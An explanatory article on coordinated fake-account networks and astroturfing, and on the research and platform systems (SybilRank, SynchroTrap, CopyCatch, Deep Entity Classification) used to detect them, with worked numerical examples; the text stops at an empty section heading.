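# Networks of fake social media accounts and how platforms detect them

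## What a network of fake accounts is and how it distorts apparent opinion

A network of fake accounts is a set of accounts that one person or organisation controls and passes off as many separate people. Governments, political parties, public relations firms and private individuals have run them, usually to make an opinion, a person or a product look more popular than it is. Researchers call the practice astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass, because it imitates a grassroots movement. The networks vary widely in size. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied the comment sections of nine news, sports and entertainment sites and found that most groups of accounts with a single owner had just two members. According to DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, X (formerly Twitter) announced in August 2026 that it had identified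 a suspected Chinese farm of about 200,000 accounts. People in the field call a platform's removal of a whole network at once a takedown.

The operator is the person or organisation that controls the accounts. A bot account uses software to produce some or all of its posts, likes or follows. A puppet account is run by hand by a person using a false identity, usually along with several others. Researchers often call this a "sockpuppet". The distinction between bot and puppet accounts is not always clear. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes a human user a "cyborg", and that someone who merely schedules posts might qualify. An amplifier account, run by either a person or a program, exists mainly to make other accounts look popular by liking, sharing, following or commenting.

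### Automated, false or coordinated

In everyday use, people call an account a "bot" without distinguishing whether software runs it, whether its identity is false, and whether it coordinates with other accounts. Each of these can be true without the others.

Automation, false identity and coordination can occur separately. A weather bot that posts forecasts under its own name is automated but deceives nobody. Twitter's company statement *Bot or not* (2020) defines a bot as "an automated account — nothing more or less", and Ng and Carley's *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025) also leaves purpose out of its definition. The accounts in its data included @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information during the pandemic. A dissident who writes under an invented name has a false identity but may use no software and have no partners. Fans who agree to post the same hashtag at the same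 hour are coordinated, but they may all be who they appear to be.

| Case | Automated? | False identity? | Coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather bot under its own name | Yes | No | No |
| Dissident under an invented name | No | Yes | No |
| Fans posting one hashtag together | No | No | Yes |
| One person writing as ten commenters who agree | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software running a thousand invented voters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

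Two of these properties often occur together without the third. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) shows that coordinated behaviour does not necessarily imply automation. The Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, reportedly employed hundreds of people to write under made-up profiles. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that journalists nonetheless called its staff "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) includes the case of a single fake account, which is inauthentic but not coordinated.

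Whether the activity does harm is a separate and more subjective question. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) classes protesters who hid their identities during the Arab Spring as inauthentic but harmless, and some hate groups as authentic but harmful. It also describes how, in June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of going. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks in which false identities are central, because the teenagers had used no fake accounts.

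The confusion harms people accused of being bots or fake accounts. Twitter complained that people in power used the word "bot" to discredit opponents, and Gorwa and Guilbeault cite the Vietnamese government's pressure on Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had criticised it. The accusation also spreads without evidence. After strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots backing the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK had fallen silent, but Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* reports that analysts found no notable decline.

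### The parts of a network

Court documents and a technical advisory from July 2024 describe one network in unusual detail. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led the development of software for creating and running fake personas. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, then set up an organisation whose members had access to the software. Investigators obtained a warrant to search 968 accounts on X, many of which posed as Americans. One account, which claimed to belong to a Minneapolis resident, posted a video of Vladimir Putin talking about the history of Poland's borders.

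The operators worked through a control panel, which the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) describes as having one tab for "souls", the invented identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions those identities could carry out, such as liking, reposting or commenting. An operator could assign an action to one soul or to a whole group, so directing a hundred accounts took little more work than directing one.

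Every account needs an email address or phone number at registration, and every login comes from a device at an internet address. Independent users mostly have separate equipment, but an operator with hundreds of accounts finds it hard to avoid reusing something, and the reuse leaves traces. The Russian network, for instance, registered its accounts through email servers that depended on two domain names, both of which the FBI seized.

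The accounts served different purposes. Some had photographs, biographies and political leanings, and did most of the posting. Others had nearly empty profiles and did little except like existing posts. A third group built up activity and followers until they looked like established users, then repeated and amplified what other accounts had shared.

The leading voices in a network can be real people. *Why Bot Makers Dream of Electric Sheep*, by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, compares political operations on Twitter to herding. Real people with large followings run "shepherd" accounts, which start a message. "Sheepdog" accounts, also run by people, boost it and harass critics, and bots repeat it in bulk. A well-known figure of the American alt-right launched the hashtag #MacronLeaks under his own name two days before the final vote in the 2017 French presidential election.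 One bot then posted 294 tweets on it in three and a half hours. Human and automated accounts together produced over 46,000 tweets in less than four hours and put the subject on Twitter's trending lists.

Operators can also use hijacked accounts or paid workers. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, uncovered a network behind fake trends in Turkey that included hijacked accounts whose owners were still using them. Other operators pay "clickworkers" to like and share posts. Such accounts are harder to classify because much of their activity is ordinary human activity.

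### How a few operators change what others see

The simplest distortion is a false majority, because readers of a comment thread roughly count voices and assume that each belongs to a different person. In one exchange that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, someone used one account to call a blog possibly the best he had ever read and a second to give thanks for the compliment, and a bystander told him to stop talking to himself. Most of the same-owner pairs they studied were less obvious. In about 30% of pairs, one account supported the other in argument, in 10% one attacked the other, and the rest stayed neutral. The supporting accounts also tended to pose as different people, which the researchers read as an attempt to create an illusion of consensus.

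Fake activity reaches more people when a platform's ranking system counts it. These systems treat likes, shares and sudden bursts of posting as signs of interest, and they show high-scoring content to more people. A fake like therefore affects readers who never see the account that gave it. Elmas and colleagues found that more than 108,000 accounts had promoted over 19,000 fake trends on Twitter. These trends made up at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten worldwide.

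Fake trends differed in how far they spread after reaching the trending list. Popular users carried one for a candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election to a wider public, while one advertising a café drew no response from outside the network. A trending list gives an operator a brief audience, and any further spread depends on real people. Separate evidence covers how often networks reach people or change their views.

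Fake accounts can also amplify a real grievance. When the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in August 2025, the earliest complaints came from human-run accounts, and bots took them up afterwards. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reports that the analytics firm PeakMetrics estimated that bots wrote 24% of about two million posts on the affair. That is a vendor's estimate, but even if it is right, people wrote about three quarters of the posts, so the outrage was real, though bots may have made it look larger than it was.

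By contrast, operators use flooding to make other people's posts harder to find. During protests over elections in Russia in 2011, a bot campaign filled the hashtags that activists were using, so anyone looking there for news of the protests had to search through the bots' posts to find it. Ng and Carley mention similar flooding of news streams against dissidents in the Arab Spring. The posts don't need to persuade anyone or even make sense, so their quality is a poor measure of how well the accounts serve their purpose.

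Finally, journalists can spread fake opinion beyond the platform. In *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Lukito, Suk and colleagues examined American news articles that quoted tweets from the Internet Research Agency. Reporters used most of the embedded tweets for their opinions, presenting them as the words of everyday users in a collection meant to represent public sentiment. The tweets then reached readers who might never have opened Twitter, with the added credibility of having been chosen by a newspaper.

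### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 2,000 real people each leave one comment on a plan to close a street to cars, with 800 in favour and 1,200 against, so support is 40%. Three operators who favour the plan run 100 fake accounts each. If every fake account posts *k* comments, apparent support becomes (800 + 300*k*) / (2,000 + 300*k*).

| Comments per fake account | Fake share of all comments | Apparent support |
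|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 13% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 54% |
| 5 | 43% | 66% |

Two comments per account are enough to reverse the majority, though no real person has changed their mind.

Ranking comments by likes makes opinion even easier to distort. Suppose the site puts the most-liked comments at the top, and the most-liked genuine comment has 120 likes. The operators now post only ten comments and have all 300 accounts like each one. Support across the whole thread barely changes (810 of 2,010 comments, still about 40%), but the ten fake comments have 300 likes each and fill the top ten places. A reader who stops there sees unanimous support for a plan that 60% of real commenters oppose. This example assumes that the site counts every like equally and removes nothing, though platforms try to prevent such manipulation.

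### What platforms can see and what outsiders can see

A platform sees the internet address behind each login, the device, the times of use and the data the user gave at registration. Academic researchers usually have none of this, so they work from public profiles, public posts and the timing of both. Gorwa and Guilbeault list internet addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints (combinations of settings that can identify a particular browser) among the data that outsiders lack.

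It is easy to misjudge individual accounts from public data. Twitter objected that outside bot-detection tools treated a username full of digits or a missing photograph as suspicious, even though Twitter itself had suggested many of those usernames and some activists had good reason to hide their faces. Someone who posts about the Super Bowl a hundred times in a day may just be a football fan. Twitter had an interest in playing down its bot problem, but the objection is sound. Relying on human judgement doesn't solve the problem either. Ng and Carley cite a study in which security students identified bots about as well as random guessing would.

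Independent researchers have one advantage over platforms because they can follow the same personas and messages across several services, while each platform sees what happens on its own. DiResta, who spent years analysing takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that this wider evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not.

The disagreements were often about attribution, which means identifying who runs a network, not just establishing that it is fake. DiResta explains that login data might make a platform confident that a network operated from China without showing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Careful operators can also disguise their internet addresses. The detailed attribution in the RT case, which included individuals' roles, came from a criminal investigation with search warrants.

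### Precision, recall and base rate

Any method that flags accounts will wrongly flag some real people and miss some fakes. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. Recall is the share of all fake accounts that the method flags. In the invented street debate, suppose a detector flags 250 of the 2,300 accounts and 200 of those are fake. Its precision is 80%, and because 300 of the accounts are fake, its recall is 67%. It has also wrongly flagged 50 of the 2,000 real people, or 2.5%.

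Kumar and colleagues chose strict rules to avoid linking unrelated accounts. Using anonymised internet addresses from Disqus, the company that hosted the comment sections, they linked two accounts only if both had posted from the same address in the same discussion within 15 minutes, and had done so in at least three discussions. They also excluded the most heavily used addresses, which might be shared by a whole office or country. Looser rules would have found more puppet accounts but also led to more false accusations.

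How much a given error rate matters depends on the base rate, the share of examined accounts that are fake. In the street debate it was 13%. The rules just described picked out 3,656 accounts among 2.9 million, or about 0.13%. On 100,000 accounts with that base rate, the invented detector would catch 84 of the 126 fakes but also wrongly flag 2.5% of the real users, or about 2,500 people. Its precision would fall from 80% to 3%, even though its error rates had not changed.

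Nobody knows with any certainty what share of a whole platform's accounts are fake. Ng and Carley put bots at about 20% of users in Twitter discussions of seven events, rising to 43% for the 2020 US election, but those figures come from a classifier and include its errors. The 0.13% figure instead counts people with more than one account, including some who made no secret of it. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) warns that even slight differences in definition can produce disagreements about the extent of the problem.

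Looking at more than one account at a time helps to detect puppets. Kumar and colleagues also trained models to recognise puppet accounts and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.68 at identifying whether a single account was a puppet and 0.90 at identifying whether two accounts were puppets of the same person.

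## How platforms learned to find fake accounts in groups, 2002 to 2021

Computer scientists worried about fake identities before the large social networks existed. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. These systems guard against a faulty or hostile machine by giving the same job to several machines, but this protection fails if one owner is pretending to be all of them. Douceur called this a "Sybil attack", after a book about a woman with multiple personalities, and many researchers still call fake accounts "Sybils".

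He argued that in practice only a central authority that vouches for each identity can prevent the attack. A system could instead give every newcomer a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer fully occupied for, say, a minute, but an operator with fifty times the computing power could then pass as fifty newcomers. If the system sets the puzzles at different times, even one ordinary computer can solve them in turn and collect identities without limit. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't prevent the attack either. If three vouchers are enough, an operator who gets three fakes accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

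A social media company is a central authority, but it usually asks a new user for little more than an email address or phone number, so it can't be sure which accounts belong to different people. It does record who is friends with whom. An operator can buy computing power but needs a real person's consent to befriend them. From 2006 onwards, researchers used this difference to build several detectors, including SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilInfer. The researchers assumed that an operator could create any number of fakes and link them to one another, but that real people would mostly turn down requests from strangers. The fakes would then form a region of the network with only a few friendships to everyone else.

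### Spreading trust along friendships

For several years researchers tested this idea mainly in simulations, by attaching invented fake accounts to samples of real networks. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) tested their method, SybilRank, on the friendship records of a working platform, Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. Tuenti employed 14 people full-time to find and remove fakes. They reviewed about 12,000 user reports of abusive accounts a day, and only around 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

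SybilRank starts from a small number of accounts, called trust seeds, that staff have checked and found to be real. It divides a fixed amount of "trust" equally among the seeds. In each round, it splits all of each account's trust equally among that account's friends, so the total never changes. An account's new trust is the sum of T(*u*)/deg(*u*) over all its friends *u*, where T(*u*) is the trust *u* held in the previous round and deg(*u*) is the number of friends *u* has.

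The process stops after about log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts, so doubling the size of the network adds only about one round. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks all accounts by the result, with the accounts most likely to be fake at the bottom.

Both the early stop and the division matter. Trust spreads like a random walk that starts at a seed and moves to a randomly chosen friend at every step. An account's share of the trust is the probability that the walk is at that account when the process stops. A short walk that begins among real users will probably stay among them, because few friendships lead to the fakes. After a very long walk, the starting point no longer matters, and trust per friend is the same for every account.

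Without the division, popular accounts would rank high because many friends pass trust to them. Real people with few friends would look suspicious, and an operator could raise a fake's rank by linking it to many other fakes. Google's PageRank ranks web pages with similar arithmetic, but its imaginary walker sometimes jumps to a random page. On a social network, such jumps would give the fakes some trust in every round.

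In an invented network of seven accounts, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are real, and X, Y and Z are fakes. Ben and Cleo are friends with each other and with Ana and Dan. The three fakes are friends with one another. Dan has also accepted a request from X, which is the only friendship between a real account and a fake one. Ben and Cleo are the seeds and start with 270 units of trust each. The base-2 logarithm of seven is 2.8, so the process runs for three rounds.

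| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trust per friend after round 3 | Trust per friend after very many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Ben (seed) | 3 | 270 | 90 | 180 | 110 | 37 | 30 |
| Cleo (seed) | 3 | 270 | 90 | 180 | 110 | 37 | 30 |
| Dan | 3 | 0 | 180 | 60 | 140 | 47 | 30 |
| X (fake) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 7 | 30 |
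| Y (fake) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Z (fake) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

In the first round, Ben gives 90 units of trust each to Ana, Cleo and Dan, and Cleo gives the same to Ana, Ben and Dan. Trust reaches the fake accounts only in the second round, when Dan passes a third of his 180 units to X. After the third round, the lowest real account has 37 units per friend and the highest fake has 10. If the process went on indefinitely, all seven accounts would have 30 units per friend, and the ranking could not separate real accounts from fake ones.

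Real users also form clusters, for instance around a city or a university, and trust that starts in one cluster may be slow to reach another. The team therefore ran a standard community-finding program on Tuenti's network of 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendships. The program found 25 communities with more than 100,000 members each. Staff inspected four accounts in each community, and those that passed became seeds.

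Staff inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. They then checked a random sample of 100 accounts from each successive group of 50,000. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could check those 200,000 accounts in about 570 hours and find about 180,000 fakes, while finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

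These figures measure precision. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't calculate SybilRank's recall. Above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts, the proportion of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attributed this drop to fakes that had made many real friends. The team had also removed friendships from accounts with extremely large numbers of friends, and had put off judging very new users, who have few friends whether they are real or not. They recommended using the ranking to decide which accounts staff should inspect first, but did not think it reliable enough for automatic suspensions.

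To escape SybilRank, a large network of fakes needs many friendships with real users. Cao and colleagues proved that each such friendship lets only about log *n* fakes rank above real users, provided that these friendships are distributed at random and that real users are well connected. If real people are careful about strangers, it is hard for an operator to get enough friendships to hide a large network.

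### Fakes with real friends

*The Socialbot Network* (2011), by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, reports a test of how careful people are about accepting friend requests. With approval from their university's ethics board, the researchers ran 102 fake accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. Software controlled the accounts, which had 49 invented male profiles and 53 female ones. They first sent friend requests to 5,053 users chosen at random, and 19.3% accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for requests from female profiles and 15.9% for those from male profiles.

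The accounts then sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, and this time 54.6% said yes. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching about 80% when the fake account and its target shared eleven or more. People evidently treated a mutual friend as vouching for the account, so the weakness that Douceur had described in computer networks also appeared among people. Altogether the accounts sent 8,570 requests and had 3,055 accepted, which gave each fake account an average of about 30 real friends.

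Facebook's automatic defences did little to stop the fake accounts. Boshmaf and colleagues found that the company blocked 20 of the 102, all 20 with female profiles, because users had flagged them as spam. They saw no sign that Facebook had noticed an organised campaign, and concluded that systems should not rely on Facebook friendships to separate real people from fakes.

SybilRank was unreliable in simulation even when fakes had far fewer than thirty real friends each. Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 simulated fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users and varied the number of friendships between the two groups. With 1,500 such friendships, or 0.3 per fake, SybilRank ranked a random real user above a random fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The real users in the sample had only about eight friends each, so the results don't carry over directly to the whole of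 Facebook, but the gap between 0.3 and thirty friendships per fake is wide. Cao and colleagues said they had designed SybilRank for large networks of cheaply made accounts, whose operators can't put much work into each one.

The socialbots were an experiment, and commercial operators might have behaved differently. Evidence about those came from Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, had access to the company's internal records and began with 1,000 known fakes and 1,000 real accounts, which volunteers had checked by hand. The fakes differed from the real accounts mainly in how they made friends:

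- They sent far more friend requests.
- People accepted 26% of their requests on average, against 79% for real users.
- About 80% of the fakes accepted every request that they received.
- Their friends rarely knew one another. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how many of a user's friends are also friends with each other, fakes averaged 0.0006 and real users 0.0386.

A simple rule that combined three of these signs (the rate of requests, the share accepted and the links among friends) caught 98.7% of the fakes in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. A more complex machine-learning model did about equally well. Half the accounts in the sample were fake, but fakes were much rarer on the whole platform, so these error rates are a poor guide to precision there.

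Renren began using an adjustable version of the rule in August 2010 and banned about 100,000 accounts with it in six months. Yang and colleagues used complaints to estimate how many bans were wrongful. During two weeks in December 2010, complaints amounted to about 1.5% of bans, and nearly half of the complaints came from operators trying to recover their fake accounts. The researchers treated 1.5% as an upper limit on mistakes, but that is too low for an upper limit because some people who are wrongly banned will leave without complaining.

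When the researchers added about 560,000 fakes that Renren had caught by other means, the result was more damaging to friendship-based detection. Only about 20% of the combined set had even one friend who was also a known fake, and the rest were friends only with apparently ordinary users.

The fakes that did have links to one another were not much easier to separate from real users. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 friendships inside the group and 9.8 million with real users, or about 73 outside friendships for every one inside. Even the friendships between fakes looked accidental. An operator trying to make the accounts look established would have linked them to each other before sending requests to strangers, but in a sample of 1,000 fakes from this group, those links were scattered almost at random through the order in which each account made its friendships.

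Yang and colleagues found a likely explanation in the commercial software that operators used. The programs targeted popular users, who accept strangers more readily. Successful fake accounts become popular too, so another operator's software could target them, and fake accounts accept nearly every request.

The invented network shows how much this matters. Suppose X, Y and Z are no longer friends with one another and each has two real friends instead: Ana and Dan for X, Ben and Dan for Y, and Ana and Cleo for Z. After the same three rounds, Y and Z have about 23 units per friend, while Ben and Cleo, the two accounts staff had checked, have about 22.

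SybilRank did so well at Tuenti partly because people could join only by invitation, so every fake began with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake. Renren had no such rule. The two studies also found their fakes in different ways. Tuenti's staff inspected the accounts that SybilRank had ranked lowest, which were bound to be poorly connected to real users. Many of Renren's fakes were caught because they sent spam or too many friend requests, so that sample over-represents accounts that pursued real users aggressively. Neither sample shows what all fakes on a platform look like, but together the studies show that friendship links can expose only some kinds of network.

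Some researchers tried to repair the method. *Integro* describes a system that first uses real users' activity to predict which of them are likely to accept fakes as friends. It then gives less weight to those users' friendships, so that less trust flows through them. In the first version of the invented network, a correct prediction about Dan would reduce the trust flowing along the only route to X. The system ranked accounts better than SybilRank in a large test at Tuenti, and its predictions of likely victims only had to be better than random. Operators of fake accounts have little influence over these predictions, because they depend on how real people behave.

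Facebook took up the other clue from Renren, refused friend requests. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, which judges a new account by whom it sends friend requests to and how they respond. SybilEdge scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for new users who had sent only a few requests. The platform can therefore act before a fake account collects many friends. To avoid both this system and Renren's rule, an operator has to approach fewer people and get a higher share of them to accept, giving up the rapid growth that made the accounts worth creating.

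### Accounts that act together

A fake account with many real friends still has to do the job its operator created it for. If a customer pays for 5,000 likes, about 5,000 accounts must like the same page, usually before a deadline. From about 2013, Facebook's researchers concentrated on this shared behaviour, because operators can't deliver the likes they sell without it.

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) designed the first such system, *CopyCatch*, to separate fake likes, which spammers produced for profit, from those of ordinary users. It uses only the record of which user liked which Page (a public profile for a business, celebrity or cause) and when. It searches for "lockstep" behaviour, in which a group of users likes the same Pages, with the likes for each Page falling within a limited period.

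CopyCatch can detect fake accounts even when neither the accounts nor the Pages they like look odd on their own. For example, 300 users might all like a dentist in Ohio within one two-hour period, a phone-case shop within another and an unknown singer within a third. Thousands of real people may like a famous singer on the day of a new album, but the same people are unlikely to also like the same dentist and phone-case shop at the same times. To avoid CopyCatch, operators must stop using the same accounts for one customer after another on a tight schedule, but they reuse accounts to spread the cost of making them.

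CopyCatch relied on the fact that a user can like a Page only once. Other abuse is repeated, such as uploading spam photographs day after day. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) introduced SynchroTrap to handle both one-time and repeated actions. They had noticed malicious accounts acting together in cases that Facebook had already caught. In one case, 450 accounts spent a week uploading photographs that advertised diet pills, all using the same few internet addresses and switching between them together. Over the same week, the uploads of 450 ordinary users came from many different addresses at scattered times.

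They attributed the pattern to the operator's costs. Machines and staff cost money for as long as they are in use, so an operator runs many accounts from a few machines in limited sessions. Operators also face deadlines, because customers order a set number of followers or likes within a set number of days.

SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and an object. The object may be the target of the action, such as a Page or an Instagram account, or its source, such as an internet address. Two actions by different users match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The system then scores each pair of users by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions that the two performed between them:

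similarity = matches / (actions of first user + actions of second user − matches)

Suppose one account follows ten people on Instagram in a week, another follows eight, and six of these follows match. The two accounts performed 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 distinct actions, so their similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. If they had followed the same six people but always several days apart, there would be no matches and the score would be 0. Subtracting 6 avoids counting the matched actions twice, and dividing by the number of distinct actions keeps very active accounts from looking similar to everyone.

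Next, SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose score is above a threshold and treats all accounts connected through such links as one cluster. If P resembles Q and Q resembles R, all three go in the same cluster, even if P and R have never acted at the same time. This helps when an operator uses accounts in shifts, but one mistaken link can also pull an innocent user into a cluster. The system flags only clusters above a certain size. Facebook kept its thresholds secret and chose them to avoid accusing real users, which meant missing some fakes.

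Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, which made about 180 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare. A typical campaign involved only a few thousand accounts. SynchroTrap therefore compared only users who shared an object, and it handled each kind of activity separately. It counted matches each day and added them up over a week. On 200 machines, the daily comparison took a few hours and the weekly one about 15 hours.

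A shared internet address was not enough to identify fake accounts. Most addresses at Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. Kumar and colleagues had excluded the busiest addresses from their study of comment sections for the same reason. SynchroTrap could include busy addresses because it grouped accounts only if they also repeatedly acted at similar times.

Facebook ran the system on five kinds of activity, and the researchers examined its results for August 2013 in detail:

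| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 357 million | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 65 million | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 4 million | 100% |
| Uploading photographs | 29 | 120,000 | 48 million | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 29 million | 100% |

The system flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Accounts in the Page campaigns had given nearly 490 likes each. Over its first ten months or so, the system caught about 274,000 accounts a week on average. Facebook's security staff measured its precision by inspecting random samples of the flagged accounts. As at Tuenti, nobody could calculate recall, because nobody knew how many fake accounts had gone unnoticed.

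Some of the accounts had been hijacked from real people. Friendship-based methods can't reliably find these, because a hijacked account keeps its owner's friends. SynchroTrap doesn't depend on who created an account, so it could also detect accounts like the hijacked ones behind Turkey's fake trends. But its similarity score doesn't measure whether an identity is false, so fans who agree to post the same hashtag at the same hour would also score as similar if they did it often enough. Facebook dealt with this partly by asking members of large clusters to pass a test that is hard for software, cancelling the likes and follows from a campaign, and sending uploaded photographs for separate checks.

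Cao and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how many actions a network can perform on one object while its accounts stay below the similarity threshold. The total must be less than C(*w*, *w*/2) × *w* × *L*, where *w* is the number of matching windows in the detection period, *L* is the number of actions the platform allows one account in each window, and C(*w*, *w*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the windows. With four windows, the limit is 6 × 4 × *L*, or 24*L*. In the paper's own example, a week of one-hour windows, *w* is 168 and C(*w*, *w*/2) alone has 50 digits, so the limit is too high to matter in practice.

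SynchroTrap protected Facebook mainly by making fake accounts less profitable to run. To avoid matches, operators had to work more slowly, which could lose them customers with deadlines, or pay for more addresses and spread their effort over more targets, which reduced the profit on each order. Accounts that acted in one short burst could also evade SynchroTrap, because they might perform too few actions to be compared, but Facebook had other systems to detect sudden jumps in activity.

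Later, researchers outside the platforms, who could not see internet addresses or login times, applied the same idea to public posts. They built networks of accounts that shared links or hashtags unusually often.

### Judging an account by its neighbours

SynchroTrap works only on groups of accounts that do the same thing at about the same time. Facebook also wanted to find fake accounts that had not yet acted together, or that had got past its other systems, so it built Deep Entity Classification, which Xu and colleagues described in a 2021 paper of the same name. Like Botometer, the best-known public tool for scoring Twitter accounts, it classifies one account at a time, but it relies mostly on evidence from the accounts connected to that one.

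For each account, the system collects information about its direct neighbours in the network, such as friends, and about their neighbours, then pools it into averages and other summary figures, which the researchers call "deep features". An operator can choose a fake account's name, photograph and stated age, but the typical age of its friends' accounts, or the number of groups those friends have joined, depends on many other people's decisions. SybilRank uses only the pattern of friendships, whereas this system can also use the friends' characteristics and behaviour.

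A system with thousands of such features needs many labelled examples. Human reviewers can label accounts fairly reliably but slowly, while automatic rules can label millions but make many mistakes. Xu and colleagues used both, in two stages. The model first trained on the large, unreliable set and learned which combinations of features tend to accompany several kinds of abuse. Random labelling errors do limited harm at this stage because they largely cancel out over millions of examples. But the model will learn systematic errors, such as a rule regularly mistaking enthusiastic gamers for spammers. The second stage therefore trained on the small set that people had labelled, starting from what the model had learned in the first.

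Facebook ran the system continuously on all its users. Xu and colleagues estimated that it reduced the number of abusive accounts on the network by 27% beyond what Facebook's other methods had achieved. This figure is more useful than precision alone because it reflects how many abusive accounts remained on the platform. However, it is the company's own estimate, and "abusive" covers hijacked accounts and scammers as well as invented people.

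To evade this kind of detection, an operator would have to connect each fake to accounts that resemble a real person's friends, and those accounts' friends would have to look realistic too. The operator doesn't control most of these accounts. Using other fakes instead would multiply the number of convincing accounts needed, so the operator would lose the low cost per account that makes a large network affordable.

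### Half a million accounts on a few devices

Operators have not found an easy way to avoid the oldest of these clues, shared equipment. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) described the removal of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, many of them run from the same few devices. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

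The operators used the accounts to defraud people, mainly in the United States. They filled Facebook groups with AI-generated pictures, celebrity bait and emotional posts about religion or politics. Anyone who responded might be told they had won a prize and then, after moving to another service, that they had to pay a fee to receive it. The posts also contained coded strings of characters, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns, much as legitimate advertisers do. These strings gave investigators another way to connect the accounts.

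User reports would have been a poor way to find this network, because many people took the posts for ordinary junk and never reported them. The operators could keep changing the pictures and stories, but they kept using the same devices, since separate equipment for half a million accounts would have cost them much of their profit. Meta did not publish the number of devices or say how many of the accounts it had checked by hand, so outsiders cannot estimate how many real users it removed by mistake.

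Device and behaviour clues are weaker when accounts have barely been used. The same report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, created in bulk in Pakistan, with so few posts and friends that there was almost no behaviour to compare. Meta found them partly through their names, which a program had put together from Hindi characters in combinations no Hindi speaker would choose.

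## Scoring accounts one at a time, 2010 to 2023

Outside researchers had only public data, and most of their work concerns Twitter because it shared far more data than Facebook did. A group at Indiana University began in 2010 by tracking messages. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) introduced its system, Truthy, which followed how an idea spread from user to user and paid less attention to what the tweets said. The group reasoned that spammers want people to click on links, so their accounts post many links, at intervals that help identify them. Someone faking a consensus may do neither, so a check designed for spam could miss them.

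Truthy grouped tweets that shared a hashtag, link, phrase or username, and mapped the network through which each group spread. By 2012, its developers were offering it as a general tool for studying social networks (*Truthy*, 2012).

According to *Its All in a Name* (2018), work on classifying accounts began in earnest in 2010, when one team sorted Twitter users into humans, bots and cyborgs. In 2011 researchers at Texas A&M University set up "honeypots", decoy accounts that ordinary users had little reason to contact, and caught thousands of suspected bots. The Indiana group used this collection to train a program that could score any public account. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) reported in *BotOrNot* that the program had handled more than a million requests since its release in May 2014. The group later renamed it Botometer.

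### A contest with known answers

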